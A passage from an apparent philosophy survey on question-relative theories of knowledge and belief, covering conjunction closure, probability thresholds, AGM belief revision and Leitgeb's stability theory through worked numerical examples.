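Hong replies that the question can vary within the sentence. "Every reporter went to a local bar" usually means that each reporter went to a bar near him or her, not that they all went to one near the speaker. Similarly, "Jill knows a lot about physics" can mean that Jill knows many propositions about physics, each as the answer to whether it is true. Schaffer treated "On every test, Mikey knows that the drink is Coke" the same way. So "we know a lot" is false in every context if we hold the question fixed, but it can be true if we let the question vary, and Hong admits that this second reading is more natural.

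This reading helps with Benton's point in favour of conjunction closure, which is that it would be bizarre to say of each claim in a book that the author knows it, and then refuse to say that she knows all the claims. Hong can agree, but he denies that she knows *that all the claims are true*, which would require a single question.

Hong remarks that it would be bizarre for an author to write that she knows each claim in her book but doesn't know that it is free of errors. If she knows each claim, there are no errors, so she would be vouching for something in the first half of her statement and declining to vouch for it in the second. The oddness therefore needn't count against Hong's view, even though the first half should have a true reading. A fairer test is to say of someone else, whose book happens to contain no mistakes: "She knows every claim in it, but she doesn't know that they're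 all true." This is much easier to accept than the author's own statement.

### What happens when someone pools her answers

Suppose a hundred friends have told a host that they are coming to her party. Each is 99 per cent likely to turn up, independently of the others, and the threshold for knowledge is 95 per cent. Relative to the question of whether Ann is coming, the host can know that she is, and the same goes for each of the other friends. When the host plans the seating, the question becomes which of the hundred will come.

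On Goodman and Salow's rule, reaching the threshold means including every answer on which at most three friends are missing. So even if everyone comes, the host knows only that at least 97 will. She doesn't know that Ann, or any other particular friend, will come.

She has gained something by pooling her answers, since she had no view about the total when she was thinking only about Ann. It also seems right that she doesn't know that all hundred will come, and a sensible host would plan for some absences. But it seems wrong that she stops knowing that Ann is coming just because she starts thinking about the other guests. If someone interrupted to ask whether she knew if Ann was coming, she would say yes. Goodman and Salow can say that the interruption changes the question and so makes her answer true. Even so, she can't use this knowledge while working out who will be there, which is when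 she most needs it.

Hoek's theory of belief gives the opposite result. "Is Ann coming?" is part of "which of the hundred will come?", so by his rules, a host who has any view on the larger question must carry her belief about Ann over to it. She must also carry over her beliefs about the other guests, so she ends up believing that all hundred will come, although the probability of this is only 37 per cent. So to avoid the preface paradox in Goodman and Salow's way, we have to make belief relative to a question and also let someone believe an answer to a small question without believing it when she considers a larger question that includes the small one.

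### Giving up the threshold

If we drop the threshold, Xin can know all the true claims together, however improbable it is that they are all true. Timothy Williamson allows this because he holds that a person's evidence is everything she knows. Anything Xin knows therefore has a probability of 100 per cent on her evidence, so there are no small risks to add up. Williamson can still explain why she would be unwise to trust her deduction about the mistake. It may be very improbable, on her evidence, that she *knows* all the claims, and anyone who habitually combines claims that merely seem to be knowledge will usually go wrong.

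Hong objects that this misdescribes evidence. Suppose Anne has examined a thousand emeralds, Bill has examined the same thousand and a thousand more, and each knows on this basis that all emeralds are green. Bill seems to have more evidence for this than Anne. But if whatever Anne knows is part of her evidence, then her evidence already makes it certain that all emeralds are green, and examining more emeralds can't make it more probable.

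Sean Donahue allows that an author can know that all her claims are true even though she has good reason to think that some of them are false. In his view, her belief would be unreasonable but would still be knowledge. Hong replies that we could then say the same about Jack, who believes that the number of stars is odd because he likes odd numbers. This is a little unfair to Donahue, since the author has deduced her conclusion from things she knows and Jack hasn't. But Donahue still has to accept that someone can know something that her total evidence makes very improbable.

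The threshold also disappears on the rival theory that Goodman and Salow describe, which compares how normal situations are in each respect separately. On this theory, Xin can know all the true claims before God speaks. Afterwards, for each claim that might be the mistake, there is one possibility in which it is. None of these possibilities is more normal than any other, so she can't rule any of them out. She then knows none of the thousand claims, which is the kind of loss that Hong found so strange.

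Hong's objection to such losses relies on the principle that evidence can't destroy someone's knowledge of something by making it more probable. However, his own model breaks this principle. Suppose the question is who committed a murder, and that it was the butler:

| Suspect | Probability at first | Probability after new evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The butler | 92% | 90% |
| The cook | 7% | 2% |
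| Eight guests, together | 1% | 8% |

At first, you know that it was the butler, and therefore that it wasn't the cook. After the new evidence, the butler alone no longer reaches the threshold, so we have to add the next most plausible suspects, the cook at 2 per cent and the guests at 1 per cent each. You therefore no longer know that it wasn't the cook, even though the probability that it wasn't has risen from 93 to 98 per cent. Hong can still say that losing a thousand pieces of knowledge at once is much harder to accept than losing this one, but he can't appeal to the general principle.

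### Giving up conjunction closure

We could instead say that Xin knows every true claim, even relative to a single question, but isn't in a position to know that they are all true. This keeps the threshold and explains why she can't deduce which claim is false. But conjunction closure often seems compelling. Goodman gives an example about confidence in *Degrees of confidence are not subjective probabilities*. Juan thinks it is 90 per cent likely that he weighs at least 75 kilograms, and 90 per cent likely that he weighs at most 77. It sounds contradictory to say that he is confident of both but not confident that he weighs between 75 and 77 kilograms.

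Goodman suggests that conjunction closure for confidence holds when the claims concern a single question, such as how much Juan weighs, but can fail when they concern different questions. He considers a theory on which the context can supply several questions instead of one. On this theory, one possibility is at least as plausible as another only if its answer to every question is at least as probable. Some possibilities are then incomparable, because each has a more probable answer than the other to at least one question.

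Someone's degree of confidence in a claim is the probability of the most probable group of possibilities that meets three conditions. The claim must be true in every possibility in the group, the group must contain all the most plausible possibilities, and it must contain every possibility that is at least as plausible as one already in it. Suppose an author makes two claims in a book. The probability is 80 per cent that both are true, 10 per cent that only the first is true, and 10 per cent that only the second is true. The last two possibilities can't be ranked against each other in plausibility, so a group can include either without the other. The author's degree of confidence is therefore 90 per cent for each claim and 80 per cent for both together. If being confident requires 85 per cent, she is confident of each claim but not of their conjunction.

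If knowledge worked in the same way, Xin could know each of her true claims in one context, and conjunction closure would fail only where it seems doubtful. But God's news would again leave her confident of none of her claims, because no remaining possibility is more plausible than any other, and so any group has to include them all. Goodman's most general version can avoid this, because it lets a person have several separate opinions with no single strongest one. However, he deliberately leaves open which opinions a person can have, so the theory allows Xin to remain confident of each claim but doesn't explain why she should.

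### Measuring how much someone knows

When Hong says that we don't know a lot, he is counting propositions. He has to leave out those that depend too closely on each other, because anyone who knows *p* can also know "*p* or *q*", "*p* or *q* or *r*" and so on without end.

Habgood-Coote, in *Knowing More (About Questions)*, proposes counting answers instead. If someone says "Dorcas knows more than Xenia", it is natural to ask "about what?", so he measures how much people know relative to a question. One person knows more than another about a question if her knowledge rules out more of its complete answers. For example, the question of which of Alan and Beth came to a party has four complete answers. Knowing that Alan came rules out two of them, while knowing only that if Alan came, Beth did too rules out one.

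On this measure, the host knows an enormous amount about who is coming to her party. The question has 2¹⁰⁰ (about 1.3 × 10³⁰) complete answers, and she has ruled out all but 166,751 of them, even though she doesn't know that any particular friend will come. So whether we know a lot in a single context depends on what we count. Hong's argument shows only that we can't know many separate, uncertain claims at once.

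On Habgood-Coote's measure, two people who don't know the answer to a yes-or-no question always count as knowing the same amount, even if one has studied the subject for years. He suggests that in such cases we are really comparing what they know about another question, such as what the best evidence is. It is also unclear how to compare knowledge of different topics. Someone who has ruled out three of the four answers to one question and sixteen of the sixty-four answers to another knows everything about the first, but by a simple count of answers ruled out, she knows more about the second.

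Habgood-Coote notes that his proposal doesn't require knowledge itself to be relative to a question. Knowledge could be a relation between just a person and a proposition, and we might still need a question to measure how much somebody knows. So a defender of the standard picture can also accept that "Jill knows a lot" makes sense only relative to a topic.

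## Do knowledge and belief become unstable?

On Goodman and Salow's theory, the host stops knowing that Ann is coming to the party when she starts planning the seating, even though nobody has told her anything new and she hasn't forgotten anything. Many people would say that we don't lose knowledge this way.

A separate complaint is that, on some question-relative theories, people have to give up beliefs in response to new evidence that seems to have no bearing on them, even when the question stays the same. We expect evidence to overturn a belief only if it counts against that belief.

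### When only the question changes

*Changes* (Weatherson 2024) discusses Crispin Wright's objection to theories on which knowledge depends on practical interests. On these theories, someone can know something now that she didn't know before, although she has exactly the same evidence about it. Wright calls this an "ugly conjunction" and finds it "drastically foreign to the concept of knowledge we actually have". We can raise the same objection to the question-relative view by replacing interests with questions.

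Contextualists can reply that nobody could truly say such a thing, because the speaker's question governs "knew" as well as "knows". If the question is whether Ann is coming, the host knew and still knows, but if it is which of the hundred guests will come, she doesn't know now and didn't know before. But then, while planning the seating, the host has to say "I didn't know that Ann was coming", even though a minute ago she could truly say that she did. It would be more natural for her to say that she has known all along.

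Schaffer can reply instead that the host knows that Ann is coming, as the answer to whether Ann is coming, before, during and after planning the seating. Hoek can say the same about the host's belief. A change of question makes different knowledge relevant, but it doesn't destroy any.

The objection is therefore most serious for views like Weatherson's, on which a person's own inquiries affect whether she knows something at all. He accepts that ugly conjunctions can be true. He notes that some defenders of his kind of view could avoid them by saying that a person's evidence is what she knows, since nobody could then gain knowledge without gaining evidence. But he thinks this mostly makes the objection harder to state. It would still be odd if two people received the same information from the world and reacted to it in the same way, but knew different things.

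Weatherson's better reply is that people already gain and lose knowledge for reasons that have nothing to do with their evidence. Charlotte reads on her Kindle that a jury acquitted Henriette Caillaux, who shot the editor of *Le Figaro* in 1914. Overnight, the publisher sends out a new version of the book with the wrong verdict, but a network fault keeps it off Charlotte's Kindle. The next day she can't believe what she read, so she checks the book again. She reads the right verdict only by luck, so Weatherson thinks that she doesn't know it. The day after, the publisher sends out a corrected version. Charlotte checks again and reads the same words as before, but now she knows the verdict.

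He takes a further argument from Nilanjan Das. Suppose the first printing of the book contained the wrong verdict, and a second-hand shop had one copy from that printing and one from a later, corrected printing. Charlotte bought the later one only because she saw it first. She was lucky, so she doesn't know the verdict. But if she reads only on her Kindle, and the Kindle version never had the mistake, she couldn't easily have been misled, so she does know. What she knows about French history therefore depends on how she likes to read. More generally, a person's interests affect which situations she could easily have ended up in, and so whether she could easily have been misled.

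Weatherson also thinks critics misdescribe his view when they complain that a change of interests can't *make* someone know something. If an asteroid had hit Sarajevo in June 1914, the First World War wouldn't have started when it did. But the absence of an asteroid doesn't help explain the war. Similarly, he thinks Charlotte knows the verdict because her belief is true and rational. Her interests don't explain why she knows it, even if she wouldn't have known it with different interests.

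These replies refute the principle that people with the same evidence and the same true beliefs must have the same knowledge. But the risk of error changes in Charlotte's cases, and it doesn't change when the host turns to her seating plan, because Ann is no more likely to stay at home than before. A critic can therefore defend a narrower principle instead, that knowledge can't change if neither the evidence nor the risk of error does.

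Weatherson has a case that also challenges this principle. Suppose Charlotte believes what the book says about the acquittal but also can't give up her earlier belief that the jury found Caillaux guilty. It seems that she then doesn't know about the acquittal, however reliable the book is. He thinks a bet can have the same effect. A deity offers Charlotte dinner at her favourite bistro if the jury acquitted Caillaux, and eternity in "The Bad Place" if it didn't. Charlotte would be irrational to accept, and incoherent to refuse while treating the acquittal as settled. So she can't rationally go on treating it as settled, and on his view she no longer knows it.

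The host's case fits this explanation only in part. She would be incoherent if she planned for absences while treating it as settled that all hundred guests would come. This gives her a reason to stop treating it as settled that everyone will come, but not to stop treating it as settled that *Ann* will. That further step requires conjunction closure. The host must then give up her claim to know about at least some of the guests, and she has no reason to choose one over another.

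How much a new question disturbs someone's beliefs also depends on the question. Jovićević proves that a weak belief survives if the new question only divides up answers that the belief rules out. If you think A will win the race, you will still think so when somebody distinguishes between C winning by a nose and C winning by a length. Under Goodman and Salow's rule, firm beliefs also survive such questions, because the parts of an improbable answer are no more probable than the whole.

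A belief is at risk when the new question combines answers that the belief rules out, as when we stop distinguishing between B and C and ask only whether A will win. It is also at risk when the new question divides answers that the belief leaves open. The seating plan, for example, divides "Ann is coming" into 2⁹⁹ answers, one for each combination of the other guests.

### When new evidence arrives

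Most formal work on how beliefs should change starts from a theory that Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985, which philosophers call AGM. On this theory, a person's beliefs are consistent and include whatever follows from them, and she changes them as little as she can when she learns something. Goodman and Salow pick out five consequences of AGM and argue that only the last holds without exception:

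| Before learning *p*, you | When you learn *p*, you shouldn't | Does this hold for Goodman and Salow? |
|---|---|---|
| didn't believe that *p* was false | give up any belief | No |
| didn't believe that *p* was false | switch from believing something to believing its opposite | No |
| already believed *p* | form any new belief | No |
| already believed *p* | give up any belief | Yes, unless the question is about your own place in time |
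| already believed *p* | switch from believing something to believing its opposite | Yes, if the threshold is above about 62 per cent |

Goodman and Salow call their main example against the first principle Bias Detection. It uses the bag that contains either five red and five black balls or six red and four black. If the bag has six red balls, it is biased, and you will probably be able to work this out eventually by repeatedly drawing a ball at random and putting it back. They argue that if this were impossible, it would be hard to see how scientists could ever learn anything from repeated observations.

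Suppose that the two kinds of bag are equally likely at first and the threshold for belief is 95 per cent. After 149 draws, 89 of them red, the probability that the bag is biased is 94.5 per cent. The next ball is red, which raises the probability to 95.3 per cent, so you now believe that the bag is biased. Then you draw a black ball. You hadn't ruled this out, since even a biased bag produces a black ball 40 per cent of the time. But the probability that the bag is biased falls to 94.3 per cent, so you have to give up your belief, even though what you learned was compatible with everything you believed.

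This seems to be the right result, and it doesn't depend on making belief relative to a question. Goodman and Salow point out that the Lockean rule that you believe whatever is probable enough has the same consequence. If a belief has only just enough support, a little contrary evidence will leave it with too little, even if that evidence was quite likely to turn up.

The failure of the second principle does depend on the question. If the question is just whether the bag is biased, then your belief that it is biased leaves open every possible series of future draws, including one in which the next 27 balls are all black. After such a run, it would be more than 95 per cent probable that the bag was not biased, and you would believe that instead. Goodman and Salow suggest that we may find it hard to notice such reversals in ourselves. When we think about a long run of black balls, the question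 tends to become one that includes the run, and relative to that question we can rule the run out in advance.

The third principle fails in the case of the coin that someone flips until it lands heads. With a threshold of 99 per cent, you believe that this will take at most seven flips. If a witness then tells you that it did, the probability that it took at most six rises from 98.4 to 99.2 per cent, so you now believe that too. Goodman and Salow think we should expect this new belief, odd as it may seem, if our beliefs go beyond our evidence. You already believed what the witness tells you, but it wasn't part of your evidence until then.

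In their exception to the fourth principle, someone flips 100 coins at once, repeatedly, until they all land heads together. It seems you can believe that this will take a very long time, but no more than some enormous number of flips. When the first flip fails, as you expected, it seems you should have the same beliefs as before about how much *longer* it will take. You now leave open that it will take one flip more than your old limit, so you have given up a belief after learning something you already believed. The two kinds of instability overlap here, because "How much longer will it take?" sounds like the same question after every flip but divides up the possible outcomes differently each time.

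### A belief that no discovery would spare

The most troubling example is Goodman and Salow's Celebrity Hike. A photographer is following 101 celebrities on a hike when he finds a pole that one of them has dropped, with the fingerprints of one hand on it. Michael Jackson always hikes with a glove on his right hand, and Beyoncé with one on her left. That leaves 200 hands that could have made the prints, all equally likely. The question is who dropped the pole, and the photographer is about to find out whether the prints are from a left or right hand.

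| What he knows about the prints | Jackson | Beyoncé | Each of the other 99 | The other 99 together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 99% |
| They are from a left hand | 1% | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| They are from a right hand | 0% | 1% | 1% | 99% |

Suppose the threshold is 99 per cent. At first, the other 99 celebrities are the most probable answers, and together they reach the threshold, so the photographer believes that neither Jackson nor Beyoncé dropped the pole. If he then learns that the prints are from a left hand, Beyoncé is ruled out and the remaining 100 suspects are equally likely. He has to leave them all open, so he no longer believes that it wasn't Jackson. If the prints are from a right hand, Jackson is ruled out and he no longer believes that it wasn't Beyoncé, so either way he loses the belief that it was neither of them.

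This is much harder to accept than the loss of a belief in Bias Detection. A black ball is evidence that the bag isn't biased, but here the probability that it was neither Jackson nor Beyoncé stays at 99 per cent. The photographer can also tell in advance that he will give up the belief whatever he finds. Goodman and Salow themselves ask what business someone has holding a belief like this when they discuss a rival theory earlier in the same paper.

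The Lockean rule avoids the problem. A belief's current probability is an average of what its probability would be after each possible discovery, so if every discovery would take it below the threshold, it must already be below. Goodman and Salow's rule lacks this guarantee because it also depends on how the probability is spread over the answers. If the question were whether either Jackson or Beyoncé dropped the pole, the photographer would believe that neither did and would go on believing it.

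We could also require an answer to be many times less probable than another before the photographer can rule it out. Jackson is at first only half as likely as each of the others, so the photographer could not have ruled Jackson out and would have had no belief to lose. But Goodman and Salow report that a condition like this makes little difference to which general principles hold. Similar cases still arise when the differences in probability are more extreme.

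### Leitgeb's stability theory

Leitgeb (2014), in *The Stability Theory of Belief*, develops an account that makes beliefs much harder to dislodge. He wants to keep the idea that we should believe whatever is probable enough. Hans Rott explains in *Stability and Scepticism in the Modelling of Doxastic States* that this idea has two serious drawbacks: it lets people believe two things without believing their conjunction, and it can easily lead to inconsistent beliefs. Leitgeb avoids both by requiring a *stably* high probability. The strongest thing you believe must be more probable than not, given any proposition that is compatible with it and that the question can express. A question can express any proposition that amounts to some combination of its answers.

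This means that each answer you leave open must be more probable than all the answers you rule out put together. If one were not, you could learn that the truth was either that answer or one you had ruled out, and your belief would no longer be more probable than not.

Suppose a question has three answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, with probabilities of .5, .3 and .2. You can believe that *c* is false, because *a* and *b* are each more probable than *c*. Learning that *a* is false would weaken this belief the most, but the probability that *c* is false would then be .3/.5, or 60 per cent, which is still more than half.

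If you learned that *b* was false instead, the probability that *c* was false would fall from 80 to 71 per cent. If the threshold stayed at 80 per cent, you would have to give up your belief that *c* was false. Goodman and Salow use these numbers to show that a stably high probability doesn't by itself satisfy the first principle of AGM. Leitgeb's theory does satisfy it because, in effect, the threshold falls to 71 per cent when you learn that *b* is false, so you keep your belief.

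Suppose we divide *b* into two answers, *b*₁ and *b*₂, with a probability of .15 each. For instance, if *b* is that the train will be late, the new answers might be that it will be slightly late and that it will be very late. Each is less probable than *c*, so you can't leave them open while ruling out *c*. If you learned that the truth was either *b*₁ or *c*, the probability that *c* was false would be only .15/.35, or 43 per cent. No other way of ruling out answers passes the test either, so you now have no view about which answer is true. Yet the probability that *c* is false is still 80 per cent.

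Rott, Igor Douven, and Kevin Kelly and Hanti Lin have objected that stability often requires you to be nearly certain. If you leave *n* answers open, the least probable of them has at most 1/*n* of their total probability, yet it must be more probable than all the answers you rule out combined. Your belief must therefore have a probability of more than *n*/(*n* + 1). If it leaves 99 answers open, for example, it must be more than 99 per cent probable.

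Suppose someone will flip a coin until it lands heads. The probability that this will take exactly seven flips is 1/128, and so is the probability that it will take more than seven. These two probabilities are equal for any other number of flips too. If beliefs must be stable, you therefore can't leave open that it will take *n* flips and rule out that it will take more, even if *n* is a million and you're nearly certain that it won't take more. Goodman and Salow think such sceptical results outweigh the appeal of stability.

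Leitgeb accepts that on his theory belief depends heavily on context, including how we divide up the possibilities, but he argues that this drawback is tolerable. We can often recover a belief by asking a coarser question. If the question is whether the coin will land heads within seven flips, "yes" is 127 times as probable as "no", so you can believe that it will.

But a coarser question also gives the belief less protection, because stability concerns only evidence that can be expressed in terms of the question. If the question is only whether the bag is biased, you can believe that it is once you are more than 50 per cent confident, but the theory doesn't guarantee that you will still believe it after drawing a black ball. If the question also asks for the colour of the next ball, "biased, and the next ball is black" has to be more probable than "unbiased", so you need to be at least 71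 per cent confident that the bag is biased. If it asks for the colours of the next ten balls, "biased, and all ten are black" has to be more probable than "unbiased", so you need to be about 99.99 per cent confident.

### Significance tests

Goodman and Salow suggest that dependence on a partition is hard to avoid in any theory that summarises probabilities as plain yes-or-no beliefs. Dividing *b* in two also changes what you can believe under their own theory and Lin and Kelly's. With a threshold of 75 per cent, Goodman and Salow's rule lets you believe *c* is false before the division but not after it. If Lin and Kelly's rule lets you reject an answer when another is more than twice as probable, you can reject only *c* before the division. After it, you can also reject *b*₁ and *b*₂, and so believe *a*, which is only 50 per cent probable.

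Goodman and Salow compare this with significance tests, which statisticians use to decide whether some data would be surprising if a hypothesis were true. Whether the data count as surprising depends on the test statistic, the feature of the data that the statistician chooses to measure. Suppose a coin alternates between heads and tails for 20 tosses. Counting the heads gives ten, which is what we would expect from a fair coin. Counting how often the result changes from one toss to the next gives 19, the maximum possible, and the chance of this with a fair coin is about 1 in 500,000. Choosing a statistic groups the possible sequences, much as choosing a question does.

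The comparison suggests that a summary can do without a partition, but that doing so has drawbacks. The Lockean rule lets you believe of every ticket in a lottery that it will lose. The theory that compares how normal things are in each respect separately lets you believe things that are very improbable. Theories that depend on a partition are meant to avoid these problems. Goodman and Salow's theory guarantees that beliefs are probable and that they fit together, as long as the question stays the same. Critics who object to the dependence on a partition therefore have to say which of these guarantees they would give up.

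However, many people already regard this kind of sensitivity as a fault in significance tests. Suppose a coin lands heads nine times and tails three times. If the experimenter had planned to toss it 12 times, the chance of three or fewer tails with a fair coin is 7.3 per cent. If she had planned to stop at the third tail, the chance of needing at least 12 tosses is 3.3 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, only the second result is significant, although the coin landed the same way in both cases. Critics of these tests think that the experimenter's plans shouldn't affect what we conclude about the coin from the tosses. They are unlikely to find it reassuring that a question can affect what we believe in a similar way.

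Statisticians can also limit the problem by choosing the statistic before they see the data and reporting their choice. However, people who say that the host knows Ann is coming seldom say which question they have in mind. This does no harm if the question is clear from the conversation. But if two people have different questions in mind without realising it, they may disagree about whether the host knows, even if they agree about how likely Ann is to come.
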